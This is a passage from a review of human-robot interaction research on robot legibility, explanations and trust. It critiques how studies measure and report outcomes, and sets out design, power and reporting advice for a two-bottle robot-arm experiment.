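If an action is three times as likely for someone who wants a tissue as for someone who wants the cup beside it, it scores log 3, or about 1.1. An action that is equally likely for both scores 0. The robot multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to a measure of how close the action brings the robot to the object. Unlike the score for a whole path, this one can be recalculated at every moment as the person steers.

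Twenty people steered a dot in a simulation with two targets close together. The researchers paused the simulation halfway and asked each person whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on legibility | Said the robot understood | Named the robot's guess correctly | Intuitiveness (1–10) | Collaboration (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
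| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With no weight on legibility, participants identified the robot's guess about as often as they would have by chance. Increasing the weight from 5 to 10 raised the average rating for intuitiveness but not for collaboration, and some participants found the robot too assertive at the higher weight.

In a second experiment, 15 people steered a real robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance, they used 27% less joystick input and rated the collaboration at 8.17 instead of 5.28, but the task took 12% longer. A designer would probably choose the legible version to reduce effort for a user with limited movement, but would reject it if speed were the only criterion.

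These experiments did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when a legible belief matters most. If the robot's guess was nearly always correct, participants could identify it just by naming their own target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate confident mistakes, and that strong assistance could make such a mistake more obvious but also harder to override. Researchers could make the robot pursue the wrong object on some trials, then measure how soon people notice and how much effort they need to correct it.

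## What do studies of robot explanations measure, and can their results be pooled?

Researchers have no formula like the legibility score for evaluating a robot's explanations in speech, text or images, so they have to decide what an explanation should achieve and how to measure it. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, a robot that can explain its actions is supposed to make a better impression, be more reliable, seem more trustworthy and often improve its team's performance. An explanation could do any one of these things without the others, so readers need to know what the researchers measured to interpret a claim that explanations "worked".

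### Twenty-two positive results and no negative ones

In their 2021 review, Wallkötter and colleagues sorted the results of earlier studies under three headings. Studies usually measured *trust* with questionnaires. *Robustness* meant avoiding failure, measured for example by how often a person and a robot reached their goal. *Efficiency* meant how quickly they finished. The table shows how many papers fell into each group, and one paper can appear in several rows.

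| Outcome | Positive | Non-significant | Negative | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers concluded that explainability clearly helps virtual agents build trust, and found some evidence that it does the same for physical robots. They also concluded that it can make failures less likely. They found the evidence on efficiency mixed, and suggested that the time people spend taking in an explanation may cancel out the time it saves.

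The tally is weaker evidence than it looks because eight of the 18 results on trust come from papers that ran no statistical test. Anjomshoae and colleagues found a similar problem in their 2019 review, where 32% of papers had no evaluation and another 59% had only an informal user study. A tally also counts small and large experiments equally and ignores effect size.

The absence of negative results is also suspicious, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish disappointing findings. Explanations can do harm. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, described earlier, telling people the age of the agent's information removed the benefit of telling them the agent's reasons.

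The headings are broad. Under trust, Wallkötter and colleagues included people's willingness to agree with a robot's decision, their agreement with its plan and their confidence that they knew how it worked inside. If a robot explains that its sensors can't detect glass, a listener may feel more confident about how it works but less willing to follow it through a glass door. Many of the studies also used trust scales their researchers had made themselves, so participants in two studies in the same cell may have answered quite different questions.

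The two meanings of "accuracy" mentioned earlier cause similar trouble. In the paper by Chao and colleagues, accuracy is the robot's performance after a lesson, which the reviewers count as robustness. In the paper by Baraka and Veloso, it is people's ratings of their own predictions, which the reviewers count as trust. High accuracy in the first paper would mean that the robot had learned its task well, whatever its teacher thought of it. In the second, it would mean that observers felt sure of the robot's next move, though they might be wrong. A reader could easily assume a third meaning, the share of moves that people predict correctly, which neither paper used.

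The tally may also contain mistakes. The review's text cites one study as finding no significant effect on robustness, but the table lists that study only under trust.

### What do people judge in recent studies?

Recent experiments are just as varied. *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) describes a mobile robot that explains how it navigates among people. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot guide dog that announces obstacles and turns. Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026), in *HiBRIDGE*, studied a robot that takes part in group conversations and must choose whom to address and what kind of remark to make.

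Two other studies address different questions. The survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* explored when people want an explanation from a kitchen robot and what that explanation should contain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is about a robot arm that explains to its human teacher which feature of a task it hasn't learned properly.

| Study | Word used | What the robot explains | Who judges | Measure |
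|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust Through Transparency* | Explainability | Its navigation | 30 students and faculty who watched it | Ratings of trust, clarity and transparency, combined into one number |
| Young and colleagues | Explainability | Obstacles and upcoming movements | 12 people whom it led along a hallway | Ratings of trust and of satisfaction with the explanations |
| Nigro and colleagues | Interpretability | Whom it addresses and how | 20 people who watched clips online | Ratings, a choice between explanations, and prediction of a hidden choice |
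| *Effective Explanations* | Effective explanation | A surprising action in a kitchen | 33 people who read scenarios | Surprise, wish for an explanation, and usefulness ratings |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Explanation | A feature it needs to learn about | People who teach the robot | The demonstrations they give next |

*Robots That Know What to Ask* comes closest to testing transparency as Chao and colleagues defined it, because it evaluates explanations by the demonstrations that teachers give next. It compares the explanations with two alternatives. In one, the robot asks for demonstrations without context. In the other, the robot first carries out the task as it has learned it so far, and the person has to work out what is wrong.

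*Trust Through Transparency* combines three kinds of rating into an "explainability factor" between 0 and 1, and sets it to 0 for every run without explanations. A robot that explains itself therefore can't score lower than one that doesn't. The separate ratings are more informative. Trust rose by 16.7% and understanding by 23.3%, which would be five and seven people out of 30.

The study also reports a preference score, calculated as

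Preference score = (people who prefer explanations + ½ × neutral people) ÷ all participants × 100

With 22 people in favour and 6 neutral, the score should be 83.3%, but the reported score is 76.7%. Either the counts or the reported score must be wrong, although most participants favoured explanations either way.

### A guide dog that talks

Young and colleagues compared three versions of their guide dog. The first mentioned only obstacles, as in "Chairs detected left side, far away", and spoke about every three seconds. The second spoke as often but also used the planned route, so it could announce turns. The third used the route and a longer history of camera images, and spoke every two seconds. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

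People were most satisfied with the version that combined obstacles and route at the slower pace. It averaged 3.74 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for the talkative version and 3.30 for obstacles only. Only the difference from the talkative version remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust followed the same pattern (3.81 against 3.49 for the talkative version), but that difference was not significant after the correction.

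The choice of version accounted for about 7% of the variance in satisfaction and 4% in trust. Young and colleagues attribute these low figures to the small sample, but a small sample makes estimates less precise without systematically lowering them. All three versions talked, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a talking guide dog more than a silent one.

The strongest result was a correlation of .949 between satisfaction and trust, which means the two sets of ratings shared about 90% of their variance. Young and colleagues take this as a sign that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. That may be true, but the correlation could also arise because people answered both sets of questions at the same sitting, and some people give high marks to everything. The two scales also overlap, because the trust questions covered communication and predictability while the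 satisfaction questions covered how well people felt they understood the robot. With such a high correlation, it is doubtful that the study measured two separate opinions.

### People can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict

The kitchen survey measured demand for explanations. Participants saw one picture of the robot and read about tasks in which it did something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. The odds of wanting an explanation rose by a factor of 3.30 with each extra point of surprise (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62).

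The researchers describe this as making people more than three times as likely to want an explanation, but odds are not probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The published figures imply

Odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise

At the lowest level of surprise, the odds of wanting an explanation are 0.73, a probability of 42%. The probability rises to 71% and 89% at the next two levels, so it never triples. The link is strong, but even unsurprised people often wanted an explanation. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis lists 120 responses as its sample although they came from only 33 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

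Participants then rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. Explanations that named the key circumstances behind the action scored highest, at 4.38 out of 5. A longer list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and a statement of its overall goal scored only 1.59. The ratings are a useful guide to which explanations people want, but the study didn't test whether those explanations helped them understand the robot better.

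Nigro and colleagues tested participants on explanations from two versions of the robot's software. The *flat* version picks a remark and an addressee in one step, while the *hierarchical* version first makes intermediate decisions, such as whether to start a topic or respond to one. For the main test, participants watched clips that stopped just before the robot spoke. They read an explanation with the robot's choice blanked out, then guessed whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. For other clips, they guessed without an explanation.

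Neither kind of explanation improved the guesses. But when participants saw both kinds side by side and had to say which better matched the robot's behaviour, they chose the hierarchical one 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times, with 7 votes for both and 5 for neither. This difference was significant (p = .014). The hierarchical explanations also scored slightly higher on satisfaction (3.59 against 3.34) and on the researchers' own questions (4.28 against 4.18), but neither difference was significant.

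Each person guessed after only two explanations of each kind, and several remarks were often plausible, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. In a tally of studies, this one would count as positive if the outcome were preference, but as non-significant if it were satisfaction or prediction. The abstract describes the hierarchical explanations as "rated as more helpful for understanding robot behaviour", which suggests a positive result.

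"Accuracy" is also still ambiguous in the paper, because Nigro and colleagues use it both for how often their software picked the remark and addressee found in recorded conversations and for how often participants correctly guessed the robot's choice. The hierarchical software could therefore match the recordings well even if its explanations did not help participants guess the robot's choices.

### Feeling sure and being right

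*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates *objective* understanding, which researchers test with a task, from *subjective* understanding, which people report themselves. A typical questionnaire item for the latter is "I understand this decision algorithm".

Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, measured both in a rehabilitation unit where a robot patrolled for five weeks. The robot checked patients' rooms and alerted staff by phone if somebody had fallen or was standing alone, or if a door that should have been open was closed. The 31 participants, all nurses or nursing assistants, answered multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alarm, and rated how sure they were of each answer.

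Nineteen of them answered the questions just before and just after a hands-on tutorial. The researchers separated questions the tutorial had covered from those it hadn't, and converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Questions | Measure | Before | After | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the tutorial | How sure people felt | 0.14 | 0.53 | 1.95 |
| Covered by the tutorial | Correct answers | 0.13 | 0.42 | 1.21 |
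| Not covered | How sure people felt | 0.16 | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| Not covered | Correct answers | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The last change was not significant. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score 0.20. On topics outside the tutorial, people scored little better than that before or after it, although they felt much surer afterwards. The scores for covered topics are less reliable than they look because they come from two questions that are almost identical as printed.

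The gap persisted as staff used the robot. On topics they could not learn about, confidence rose with hours of use (r = .30) while correct answers fell (r = −.40). On topics they could have learned, confidence rose strongly (r = .62) but correct answers did not rise significantly (r = .10). These correlations come from 67 questionnaires, and the same people often answered several, so their exact size is uncertain. Heavy users may also have differed from light users in other ways.

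Gebellí and colleagues suggest that working with the robot raised staff's confidence in general, and that nothing corrected their wrong beliefs. The staff's own reasons fit this account, since they often said they had guessed an answer even when they felt moderately sure of it. The robot's app gave further explanation only to those who pressed its "explain me more" button during an alert.

Objective understanding also covers several abilities. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), people who learned about a robot's architecture (its parts and how they fit together) became better at naming its hardware. This knowledge alone didn't help them explain the robot's errors, probably because they couldn't tell what state the robot was in at the time. The researchers report that a visualisation during the interaction did help. The architecture lesson would therefore have seemed effective in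 a study that tested only hardware knowledge, but not in one that tested only error explanations.

### Trust in a robot that is wrong

Chen and colleagues pointed out that people should trust an agent less when they learn that it is unreliable. A rise in trust is therefore an improvement only if people's decisions don't get worse.

Researchers have compared explanations from reliable and unreliable robots. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people carried out three missions with a robot that judged whether places were safe. The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera, so it missed threats that it needed to see.

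Both robots always announced their verdict. Some participants also heard how confident the robot was, and others heard what two or three of its sensors had detected. The robot's ability and the type of explanation both affected people's trust and the share of decisions they got right. With the faulty robot, better explanations went together with better decisions. One plausible reason is that people could check the verdict against what individual sensors had detected.

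In the convoy experiment, by contrast, adding the age of the information went with more trust but worse choices of route. The guide dog study contains a hint of the same problem. Both participants with impaired sight liked the robot's definite way of speaking, and one of them said that it "wasn't guessing". But confident speech doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The two versions that used the route sometimes announced turns that didn't exist, and one of them received the highest ratings. The robot also failed to detect walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Young and colleagues didn't vary how definite the robot sounded, so they can't say how much this affected trust.

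Trust and good decisions can also improve together. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people managed uninhabited vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. With a more transparent display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more. When their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display did not improve accuracy further.

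Many experiments can't distinguish these cases because participants never have to rely on the robot. In the picture-story experiment from *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, changing the robot's explainability or legibility affected how much people trusted its performance and morals. Participants had only read about the robot, so the result doesn't show whether the change would help them rely on it at the right times.

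An explanation can also be convincing without being true. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, examined eight studies of robots' and people's beliefs about each other's minds and found that none had checked whether the explanations matched the robot's actual reasoning. Their scoring was crude, since they counted any study with human participants as having tested whether explanations were concise and plausible. But the gap they found is real for many robots that give explanations. Nigro and colleagues, for example, took their explanations from a decision tree that imitates the choices of the robot's neural network, so the tree's reasons may differ from the network's.

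An explanation can match people's expectations and still be false. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people what explanations they would expect from a household robot and collected 1,800 answers. Most answers referred to mental abilities such as perceiving or wanting, and these were more common for robots that looked more human. One participant's expected explanation for a robot's ironing was "It saw creases in the fabric". If the robot actually irons every Tuesday whether or not it sees creases, that explanation is false.

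### What have meta-analyses pooled?

A meta-analysis combines results from many studies into an average. Researchers first convert each result to a common scale, such as Cohen's d, and then calculate

Average effect = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

where dᵢ is the effect in study i and wᵢ is its weight. In the simplest version, the weight is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate, so precise studies count for more. Another common version also allows for real differences between studies, which makes the weights more equal.

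The formula works with any numbers, even if they measure different things. The four effects of the nursing tutorial run from 0.29 to 1.95, and their simple average is about 1.2. Readers could take that average as a large gain in "understanding", but people learned almost nothing about topics the tutorial left out. If one lab had published only the confidence ratings and another only the test scores, a meta-analyst might have attributed the difference to their robots or participants.

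Existing meta-analyses cover automation or AI advice in general, and embodied agents are at most part of that. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled task performance measures from ten studies that made automation more transparent. She could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, but ten studies with varying results may be too few to rule out a useful benefit.

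Other researchers cite reviews including Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, for the more favourable view that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The two conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because "task performance" can include speed and many other scores. Accurate use means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, which a transparent display should help with most directly. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, examines its outcomes under separate names, which makes such differences easier to see.

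For explanations of AI advice, the comparison group matters as much as the measure. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), people who received AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no help (4,589 participants). Explanations added only a small gain over the same kind of advice without them (7,706 participants), so most of the benefit over no help probably came from the advice. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in *Explain To Decide* (2023), found that AI help with explanations improved performance over no help, but that explanations made no significant difference compared with AI output alone. Its 44 results came from only nine papers, so many of them probably shared a task, a lab or even participants.

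Haag also found that some studies reported improvements while others reported negligible or even negative effects, and that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. If the same is true of robots, the 22 positive results in the 2021 tally overstate the benefit. Across the studies Haag analysed, the type of explanation made no significant difference to performance. Wallkötter and colleagues had also noted that direct comparisons between ways of explaining often found no significant difference.

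Applying Haag's averages directly to robots would be risky. A person who reads advice on a screen can usually ignore the explanation and still see the advice. The guide dog's sentences often combine the two. For example, "chair on left, moving right" tells people where the obstacle is, what the robot will do and why. Removing the explanation would also remove information that a blind user needs to walk safely, so "advice alone" has no obvious equivalent for the guide dog.

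Results on robot explanations can be pooled if the studies measure the same outcome and compare the same things, but few recent ones do. Young and colleagues and Nigro and colleagues both used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a published questionnaire, although Young and colleagues adapted it. Sharing a scale isn't enough to make their results suitable for averaging, because the guide dog study compared different amounts of information and the conversation study compared two ways of structuring a decision. Neither collected satisfaction ratings for a robot that explained nothing, so averaging their results would not estimate the effect of explaining.

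## How should a study be designed and reported so that others can compare with it?

Results on understandable robots are hard to combine because studies measure and compare different things, and researchers often don't report either explicitly. They can avoid this by making a few decisions before they film anything, then publishing those decisions. Suppose a team wants to know whether a curved reach for one of the two bottles reveals the arm's goal earlier than a direct reach does.

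### Five decisions before filming

| Decision | In this study |
|---|---|
| What people infer | Which bottle the arm will pick up |
| Who infers it | Adults who have never worked with the arm, viewing it from the opposite side of the table |
| When | As early in the reach as they can |
| Channel | The arm's movement, with no speech, lights or head movement |
| Observer model | People think both bottles are equally likely and expect the arm to take a short path |

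A reader could compare this study with another line by line, even if the two papers use different words for the quality they measure. To study predictability instead, the team would tell people which bottle the arm would reach for and ask where the hand would go next. To study an explanation, they would ask people why the arm reached for that bottle rather than another.

The observer model is an assumption, so the team should check it. Dragan and Srinivasa had viewers draw the path they expected before watching, and the same method would work here. If most people draw a curve, they don't expect the direct reach, so the formula's prediction doesn't apply to them.

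The arm should reach for each bottle in half the clips, so that a habit of guessing the right-hand one isn't mistaken for understanding. The bottles should have caps of different colours so that people can name a colour instead of a side, because someone facing the arm sees its right as their left.

### The reach to compare it with

The baseline should be a direct reach by the same arm, with the same speed, grip and camera position. Goyal and colleagues followed this principle in their hallway study by building every version of legible motion into one controller. If a team compares its new planner with another team's, the planners may also differ in smoothness or speed, and either difference could explain the result.

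Even so, the detour is longer than the direct reach. If the direct reach takes 2 seconds, the detour from the earlier calculation takes about 2.8 seconds at the same speed. It is better to keep the speed the same and record answers in seconds from the start of the movement, because people might react to the speed if the team sped up the detour to make the durations equal. Someone who answers after 1 second has watched 50% of the direct clip but only 36% of the detour clip, so a score based on the share of the clip watched would show an improvement where there was none.

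The team could also add a third reach that looks direct from above but rises in an arch as long as the curve. If people answered earlier for this reach too, they would probably be responding to unusual movement in general, not to the direction of the curve.

### Guesses before ratings

Participants stop the clip as soon as they know the goal, then name the colour of the cap. The team should publish response times and correct answers separately, because readers can't recover either one from a combined score.

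The clip should stay paused while people rate how sure they are and complete a questionnaire, because seeing the hand close on the bottle first could make the movement seem clearer in hindsight than it was. Nigro and colleagues also paired ratings with a performance test, but wrote some of the rating questions themselves. A published questionnaire would make the ratings easier to compare, as long as the team kept its wording. Ratings can't replace the guesses, because people can grow surer without becoming more accurate, as the nurses did.

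The team also needs a *manipulation check*, which tests whether the two versions differ in the intended way. They should compare the arm's recorded path with the planned one, since a real arm may take a curve more tightly than planned, and have a separate group of people rate how direct, fast and careful each reach looks. The ratings should differ for directness but not much for speed or care. If the two reaches produce similar guesses, the check helps the team tell whether people missed the curve or noticed it but learned nothing from it.

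### How many people?

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. In Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment, the shape of the path accounted for about 2% of the variance in legibility scores (η² = .02), which is a reasonable effect to plan for here. With two groups of equal size, it converts to Cohen's d as follows:

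d = 2 × √(η² ÷ (1 − η²)) = 2 × √(0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.29

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 192

The value 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at the usual 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The team therefore needs about 384 people in total. If they exclude 7% of participants, as Dragan and Srinivasa did in their second experiment, they should recruit about 207 per group.

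The number of people needed also depends on the measure. The team would need about 237 people per group if it recorded only whether each person guessed correctly at a fixed moment, and expected 61% to be right after the direct reach and 73% after the curved one.

Researchers sometimes plan for larger effects. *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025) assumes a moderate effect of f = 0.25, which equals d = 0.5 when there are two groups. A two-group study planned for that effect would need only 63 people per group. If the true effect were d = 0.29, that study would have about a 36% chance of detecting it, so a non-significant result would be largely uninformative.

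A within-subjects design needs fewer people, because differences such as a person's general slowness to answer cancel out. The formula becomes

n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where n is now the total number of people and r is the correlation between their scores in the two conditions. With r = .5, the team needs about 96 people, a quarter of the previous total. With r = .8, they need only 38.

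Readers need to know the assumed correlation, r, to check such a power calculation. *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction* gives a value of .5. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) reports 96.2% power with 38 people who each experienced four conditions, but its sample-size statement gives no correlation.

The saving is risky because seeing one reach can change how people interpret the next. The team could choose the bottle at random for each clip, so that people can't learn the goal from an earlier one. But after a curved reach, people may no longer expect the arm to move efficiently, so the observer model would be wrong for a direct reach that follows. Varying the order spreads this problem across the conditions without removing it. Recruiting 384 people is therefore safer for the online study.

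### When is a video enough?

Videos suit this first study because it tests what people can infer from a visible movement. Everyone sees the same reach, and large samples are affordable. But a video study can't measure whether people take the other bottle sooner or keep their hands out of the way. A person might recognise the goal early and still wait because a swinging arm looks dangerous.

Wallkötter and colleagues consider live interaction the gold standard for testing, because people then have to divide their attention. In their review, ten papers used people purely as observers and eight had them interact with a robot or another AI system. Goyal and colleagues also object to passive watching, because people near a moving robot respond to it and their response changes what happens next.

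The team could therefore follow the video study with one at a real table, where participants must pick up whichever bottle the arm leaves. They would record when each person's hand starts moving, whether it changes direction and how close it comes to the robot. Recruiting hundreds of people for this would be difficult, so the team might use a within-subjects design despite its risks. Wallkötter and colleagues praise a similar sequence of studies by Baraka and colleagues, who used crowdsourcing to design light signals for a robot and then tested them virtually and physically.

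Virtual reality is a compromise, because a participant can reach for a simulated bottle and other laboratories can use the same scene. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of research using virtual and augmented reality, notes this advantage but also finds that the field has no reporting standards, so readers struggle to tell whether an effect comes from the robot's behaviour, the measurements or the technical set-up.

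Sharing materials would let researchers test new methods on the same movements, as the ten-method comparison did for legibility scores. Goyal and colleagues have published their code and footage. The two-bottle team should publish the clips, the positions of the hand, bottles and camera, and every participant's answer, so that others could calculate new scores for the same reaches without recruiting anyone. The collection should include movements from several planners, since clips from only one could favour methods similar to that planner. Some clips should stay private for later tests, in case developers tune their methods to the public ones.

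### Frameworks for choosing a test

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), an early framework, divides evaluations into three levels. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a computed measure and no participants, *human-grounded* evaluation has people do a simplified task, and *application-grounded* evaluation has them do the real task. In the example of the two bottles, these would be the legibility formula, the video test and the study at the table.

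The levels are still useful labels for how much a result can show. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed measures mainly for methods that human experiments have already validated. The weak match between legibility scores and people's guesses supports that advice. But the framework doesn't specify what people should infer, so two human-grounded studies may measure different things.

*A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) gives more help with that choice by separating the content of an explanation, its effects, its faithfulness to the robot's actual reasoning, and its timing. Suppose the arm says it left one bottle because the contents had spoiled. Researchers could ask people to rate how clear this explanation is (content) or test what people learned from it (effects).

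The survey describes two such tests, both from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In *forward simulation*, people predict what the system will do in a new case, such as when both bottles are fresh. In *counterfactual simulation*, they say what would have to change for the system to choose differently.

Neither test shows whether the explanation is faithful. The researchers could check this by swapping the date labels and seeing whether the arm changes its choice. The survey is a good guide to the options, but researchers still have to decide which outcome matters most. It notes, for example, that an explanation may slow a team down while preventing errors. Also, many of the questionnaires it covers were written for software without a body, such as programs that classify medical images.

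Robotics researchers don't always use these methods. Bauer and colleagues discuss earlier studies on robots that reason about people's beliefs, and report that none used criteria specific to explainable AI, although some described their work as explainable AI.

### Questions from users

A study of spoken explanations also needs questions for the robot to answer. Researchers who write their own may choose ones their system handles well. They could instead use the household-robot dataset by Wachowiak and colleagues, which sorts questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. It links each question to the video or written report that prompted it, so a team can select questions from situations like its own. The team could choose them by frequency or importance but should state which, because the two would produce different tests.

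One person created the categories. To check them, a second person labelled 96 of the questions and agreed with the first on 79% (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .77). Some disagreements arose because the questions were ambiguous. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be about the robot's abilities or about the forks.

The dataset contains no reference answers, so researchers still have to decide what counts as a good answer. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that future participants also write an answer they would find satisfying.

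The mix of questions depends on who is asking. Execution details made up 23.3% of questions from people with little experience of robots but 15.7% from those with more, who asked more often about potential problems. The more experienced group had only 24 people, so these differences are uncertain, but a test for robot technicians probably shouldn't copy the overall proportions. Participants also saw each robot do a particular task only once, and people who live with a robot may ask different questions. The dataset is a good starting point for testing whether a household robot can answer questions, but it can't show whether the robot's answers help.

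### Do reporting checklists help?

Incomplete reporting limits what others can do with a study. Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a meta-analysis that found 121 relevant studies but could use only 26. They also cite a review of six years of conference papers. Most of the studies in it used custom scales, and the reviewers couldn't find the text of most of the surveys.

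Bagchi and colleagues drafted a reporting form for authors to attach to their papers. It covers the reason for the sample size, whether people met a live robot or watched a video, the order of conditions, the questions used for each rating and any changes to existing scales. Authors also list each prediction and whether the results supported it.

The form would make many of the problems described in earlier sections easier to spot, but it still allows others. Under measures, a team could enter "legibility" and "% correct" without stating what counted as correct or when people had to answer. Its notation is also confusing because N × M means N participants and M groups, whereas researchers usually use "2 × 3" for a design with two factors, one with two levels and one with three.

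In *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues turned the draft into an online form and had nine researchers whose papers had won or been nominated for awards try it. Eight found the questions clear, and seven thought making the form mandatory would benefit reviewers. Three found it somewhat too detailed, and four disagreed. The study didn't test whether another laboratory could repeat an experiment from a completed form, which would be better evidence of the form's value.

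*The RUSH Checklist* (2026) is based on wider agreement. A panel of nine drew up 116 reporting items, and 34 experts then rated their importance in two rounds of anonymous surveys. At least 70% agreed on each of the 106 items in the final list, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. The surveys show which items experts consider important, but not whether studies improve when authors use the list. The list may also be too long for many authors to complete carefully.

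Bagchi (2026), in *Call for Reviewers*, described IEEE P3108, a draft guide of 65 to 70 pages on designing and reporting studies, which its working group planned to submit for publication that year. However, the organisers of the workshop *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* found that the effort was not widely known among people attending RO-MAN, a major conference in the field.

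Competing checklists could also become as confusing as competing terms, especially if virtual reality specialists write their own, as *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* recommends. But Bagchi also helped develop the RUSH checklist, according to RC Trust's *award winning research advancing human robot interaction standards* (2026), so it and the IEEE guide may at least be compatible.

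### One vocabulary, or a plain statement of what was measured?

The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Industry Activities* describes a project to establish common terms for human-robot interaction and deal with inconsistent or conflicting definitions.

The best argument for a common vocabulary is that people find studies by searching for words. Terms vary so much that Wallkötter and colleagues couldn't guarantee their review was complete. Someone writing a safety rule or a contract also needs terms with fixed meanings. A common vocabulary seems achievable, since motion researchers have largely kept to one definition of legibility for more than a decade.

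Agreeing on terms takes time, however. IEEE approved its *Standard Terminology for Human-Robot Interaction* project in September 2021, and the IEEE Standards Association's page still lists it as active. Remote-control engineers also have little reason to give up their established meaning of "transparency". Even an agreed definition doesn't guarantee a common measure, as the three measures called "legibility" show.

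The alternative is to let authors choose their terms but require them to state what they measured. Authors in any discipline could start immediately, and they could still introduce a new term for a distinction that existing terms miss. Wallkötter and colleagues similarly ask authors to name the explanation mechanism they are studying.

This remedy depends on authors following the rule, and most papers in the 2023 transparency survey didn't define their main concept. It also does little to help people find relevant studies through searches if the statement appears only in the methods section. Journals and conferences could address both problems by requiring the statement in the abstract.

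Readers can compare two studies that use different terms if both report what people had to infer, when, and from what information. These details matter more for comparison than a shared term, which can't replace them. The abstract of the two-bottle study could state that the study measured how early people opposite a robot arm, who had not been told its goal, could name the bottle it was reaching for. The paper could call this legibility and list "transparency" and "explainability" as keywords so that people searching for those terms would find it too.
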